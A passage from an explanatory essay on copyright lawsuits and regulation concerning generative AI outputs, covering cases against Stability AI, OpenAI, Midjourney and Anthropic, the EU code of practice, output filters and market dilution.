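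A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion in a case that Getty Images, which licenses photographs, brought against Stability AI over its image model, Stable Diffusion. Getty originally claimed that some prompts produced images that copied its photographs. It dropped this claim during the trial because Stability had blocked those prompts, which in practice gave Getty what it wanted from the court. The judge therefore never decided whether the images infringed Getty's copyrights or whether blocking known prompts was enough.

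Getty also dropped its claim about training, since it couldn't show that Stability had trained the model in the UK. It still argued that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because the model's weights did not store the photographs. In December 2025, she allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

The two courts had different evidence. GEMA could show that a model reproduced particular lyrics, but Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not contain stored copies of its images. The difference in approach still matters for filters, because a filter that blocks outputs leaves the infringement in the weights in place if weights can be copies, whereas otherwise it may remove most of the legal exposure of a developer that trained its model abroad.

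Smith found that early versions of the model infringed Getty's trademarks in a small number of cases by producing images with Getty watermarks. She held Stability responsible for those watermarks and rejected its attempt to blame users.

The question of who makes the copy also reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google after its chatbot answered a request about an article on a singer's plan to bring dolphins to an aquarium near Lake Balaton. In April 2025, a Hungarian court sent the CJEU four questions, including whether a chatbot provider reproduces an article when a user's prompt refers to it and the answer displays some of its text.

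EU law gives news publishers a special right over online uses of their articles, but excludes "individual words or very short extracts". This is one of the few places where copyright legislation mentions length. The exclusion doesn't set a word count, so it gives operators no numerical limit to use in a filter.

### News articles and film characters in the United States

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its complaint included a hundred examples of GPT-4 continuing the newspaper's articles, often nearly word for word, when given their opening passages. OpenAI called such copying a rare bug that it was working to eliminate, and accused the newspaper of using deceptive prompts to produce it.

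In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead. The parties then fought over records of what ordinary users had received, and the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. Stein upheld that order in January 2026. A sample of this size could show how often copying occurs in normal use, which neither the hundred examples nor OpenAI's description of a rare bug can establish.

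Book authors have joined the same proceedings with claims about non-literal copying. In October 2025, Stein refused to dismiss their claim about output. He held that a reasonable jury could find ChatGPT's detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and its outline for an alternative sequel substantially similar to Martin's books. The ruling only let the claim continue, but it concerned plot and characters, which a filter for matching text would miss.

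ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, reports that the final written arguments on fair use were due on November 6, 2026, and that no hearing date had been set. The Authors Alliance, in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), described the suits as still pending that month.

The film studios Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of Yoda, Shrek, Elsa and many of their other characters. They argued that Midjourney could have blocked these characters, since it already blocked violent and sexual images. Midjourney claims fair use and says that its terms forbid users from infringing copyright.

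Warner Bros. Discovery filed its own suit against Midjourney in September 2025, alleging that Midjourney had at first refused to make videos of some Warner characters, then lifted the restriction and advertised the change as an improvement. If Warner can prove this, the abandoned filter would be evidence that Midjourney knew how to prevent the copying. Warner also reported that the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle" produced its heroes without naming any of them, so a list of forbidden names would not have been enough.

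The three studios have also sued MiniMax, a Chinese company that runs the video generator Hailuo. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) still listed *Disney v. Midjourney* among US suits at the end of August 2026.

The rights holder of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, sued the operator of a website whose image generator let users make pictures of the character. The operator then blocked some prompts, but related names still produced Ultraman. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court in China ordered the operator to extend the filter until ordinary prompts related to Ultraman no longer produced infringing pictures, and awarded the rights holder 10,000 yuan (about $1,400).

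This order sets a better test than the Anthropic agreement because it describes what a user should see instead of comparing the filter with an earlier version. It also doesn't require the filter to stop everyone who tries hard enough to get past it. The court refused to order the operator to delete Ultraman from the training data because the operator had not trained the model.

### The EU code and other rules

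The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how they can meet this requirement. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

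The fourth measure of the code's copyright chapter commits signatories to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way, and to forbid in their terms any infringing uses. Both commitments apply whether signatories put the model in their own product or supply it to another company. A separate measure requires them to name a contact for copyright holders and to handle complaints.

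This duty goes further than a case-by-case remedy because a developer has to act before anyone complains. But it concerns material the model trained on, so it doesn't cover a song the model happens to reproduce without having trained on it. The words "in an infringing way" also leave developers with the legal questions that a text-matching filter can't answer.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A decision on a particular model could show which safeguards the Commission considers appropriate.

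The UK has no comparable duty. In its December 2024 consultation paper, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the government asked what providers should do to avoid infringing outputs and whether copyright holders could enforce their rights against them. Most of the debate that followed was about training. The government had favored letting developers train on any work unless its owner objected, and many artists opposed this. In March 2026 the government reported to Parliament that it no longer favored this option.

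### What the rules leave unsettled

Developers have no agreed threshold of length or similarity for their filters. Neither the EU code nor the Anthropic agreement gives one, and the thresholds in existing filters range from 50 characters of prose in BloomScrub to about 150 characters of code in GitHub's filter. A statutory number would be easy to enforce, but it would encourage developers to permit every copy just below it. A more useful rule might treat a published limit as a minimum precaution and let judges find that a shorter passage infringes.

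Outsiders also have no standard public test of whether a filter works. In *Concord I*, Anthropic asked the court in December 2025 to make the publishers hand over the prompts and answers from their investigators' tests. Law360 reports that the publishers resisted, calling the request an overbroad attempt to obtain their lawyers' protected work. Each side has reasons to keep its tests private. The publishers don't want to reveal their strategy, and a developer that publishes the prompts that beat its filter may help other users beat it too. An independent evaluator could test filters with a secret set of works and publish only the failure rates, but the EU code does not require this.

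Filters mostly protect works that someone has listed. The complaint procedure in the Anthropic agreement is open only to the publishers who sued, and only for lyrics they own or control. Getty got its block after finding particular prompts and bringing an expensive lawsuit. An independent songwriter may have neither the money to sue nor the time to test each new model. The contact point in the EU code should help, though the songwriter still has to discover the copying first.

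A company can check every answer its chatbot gives, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter. For models under free and open-source licenses, the EU code lets developers warn users against infringement in the documentation instead of forbidding it in the terms. Signatories must still build in technical safeguards, and Meta's extra training of Llama shows that some can be built into the weights. However, users can train the model again, and Liu and colleagues found that further training can make a model reproduce memorized books.

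Courts have also divided responsibility between providers and users differently. Anthropic says that the user who asks for lyrics makes the copy. The publishers reply in their motion that Anthropic selected the training material and controls what Claude sends back. They add that Anthropic's approach would punish users for infringements they "never requested and could not control". The Munich court accepted an argument similar to the publishers'.

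That argument is strongest when an innocent request produces a protected work, as with Warner's superhero prompt, and weaker when a user spends an hour trying to defeat a filter. The Munich decision does not settle the second case because it relied on the simplicity of the prompts. A rule that made providers responsible for ordinary requests and users responsible for deliberate evasion would fit both cases and give providers a reason to filter. It would still be hard to apply to a company that buys access to another developer's model and turns off an optional filter.

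### Market dilution

Even a perfect filter for copied material would not stop a generator from competing with the people whose works it learned from. The generator could produce so many new, non-infringing works that existing ones sell less, which judges and regulators call market dilution. Imitation of style has come up in the US cases mainly as part of this issue.

Dilution matters in the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria thought it would often decide the issue. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Legal Newsline, that no earlier technology had "anything near the potential to flood the market with competing works". He ruled for Meta because the authors offered no real evidence that this had happened to their books. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* summarizes the result as a finding of fair use "absent evidence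 of market dilution".

Alsup had rejected the idea in *Bartz* two days earlier. He compared the authors' complaint to one that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. According to the law firm Fenwick, the two judges disagreed on whether competition from non-infringing output counts as harm.

In its report on training, the Copyright Office took the view that Chhabria later took. It admitted that the theory was "uncharted territory", but reasoned that the Copyright Act refers to any effect on the market. It suggested that if thousands of generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer by human writers. It also thought that imitations of an author's style could harm the author's market even when they copy no protected expression.

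Alsup's comparison doesn't account for scale. A school produces a few good writers over many years, whereas a fine-tuned model can imitate an author quickly and cheaply. But copyright has never protected authors from competition as such, and it would be odd for a book to infringe because it was cheap to write. Chhabria's theory avoids this result because it makes the copying of books for training harder to excuse without making the generated books infringing.

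*Concord I* will test the theory with better evidence. The publishers argue that an advertiser could have Claude write a jingle instead of paying a songwriter, and that a song with generated lyrics can replace a human-written one on a Spotify playlist. Complete Music Update describes this as an attempt to use the "toolkit" Chhabria gave future plaintiffs. In response, Anthropic cites Universal's March 2026 statement to investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue".

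Universal's statement is good evidence against large losses so far. It is weaker evidence about future losses, which also matter because the fourth factor includes harm to potential markets. The publishers also need to connect the harm to their own lyrics. If Claude had never seen these 499 songs, it might still write almost equally good jingles, and copying the songs would then have done little to create the competition. The publishers can reply that courts consider what would happen if everyone copied in the same way, and that no model could write good lyrics if developers had to leave out every protected song. Williams reports in *AI Litigation Tracker* the publishers' related argument that lyrics are useful as training data only for generating lyrics.

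If a court accepts the dilution theory, a developer can't fix the problem with a better filter. Blocking copied lyrics would leave the competing songs in place, and blocking all new lyrics would remove a use that is lawful in itself. Damages for the training or paid licenses are more likely. The Copyright Office preferred to let voluntary licensing develop before the government intervened. In December 2025, a committee of India's industry ministry proposed a compulsory system in which developers could train on any work they had lawfully obtained and would pay royalties once they earned money from the model. Songwriters would then be paid even if the model never reproduced their lyrics.
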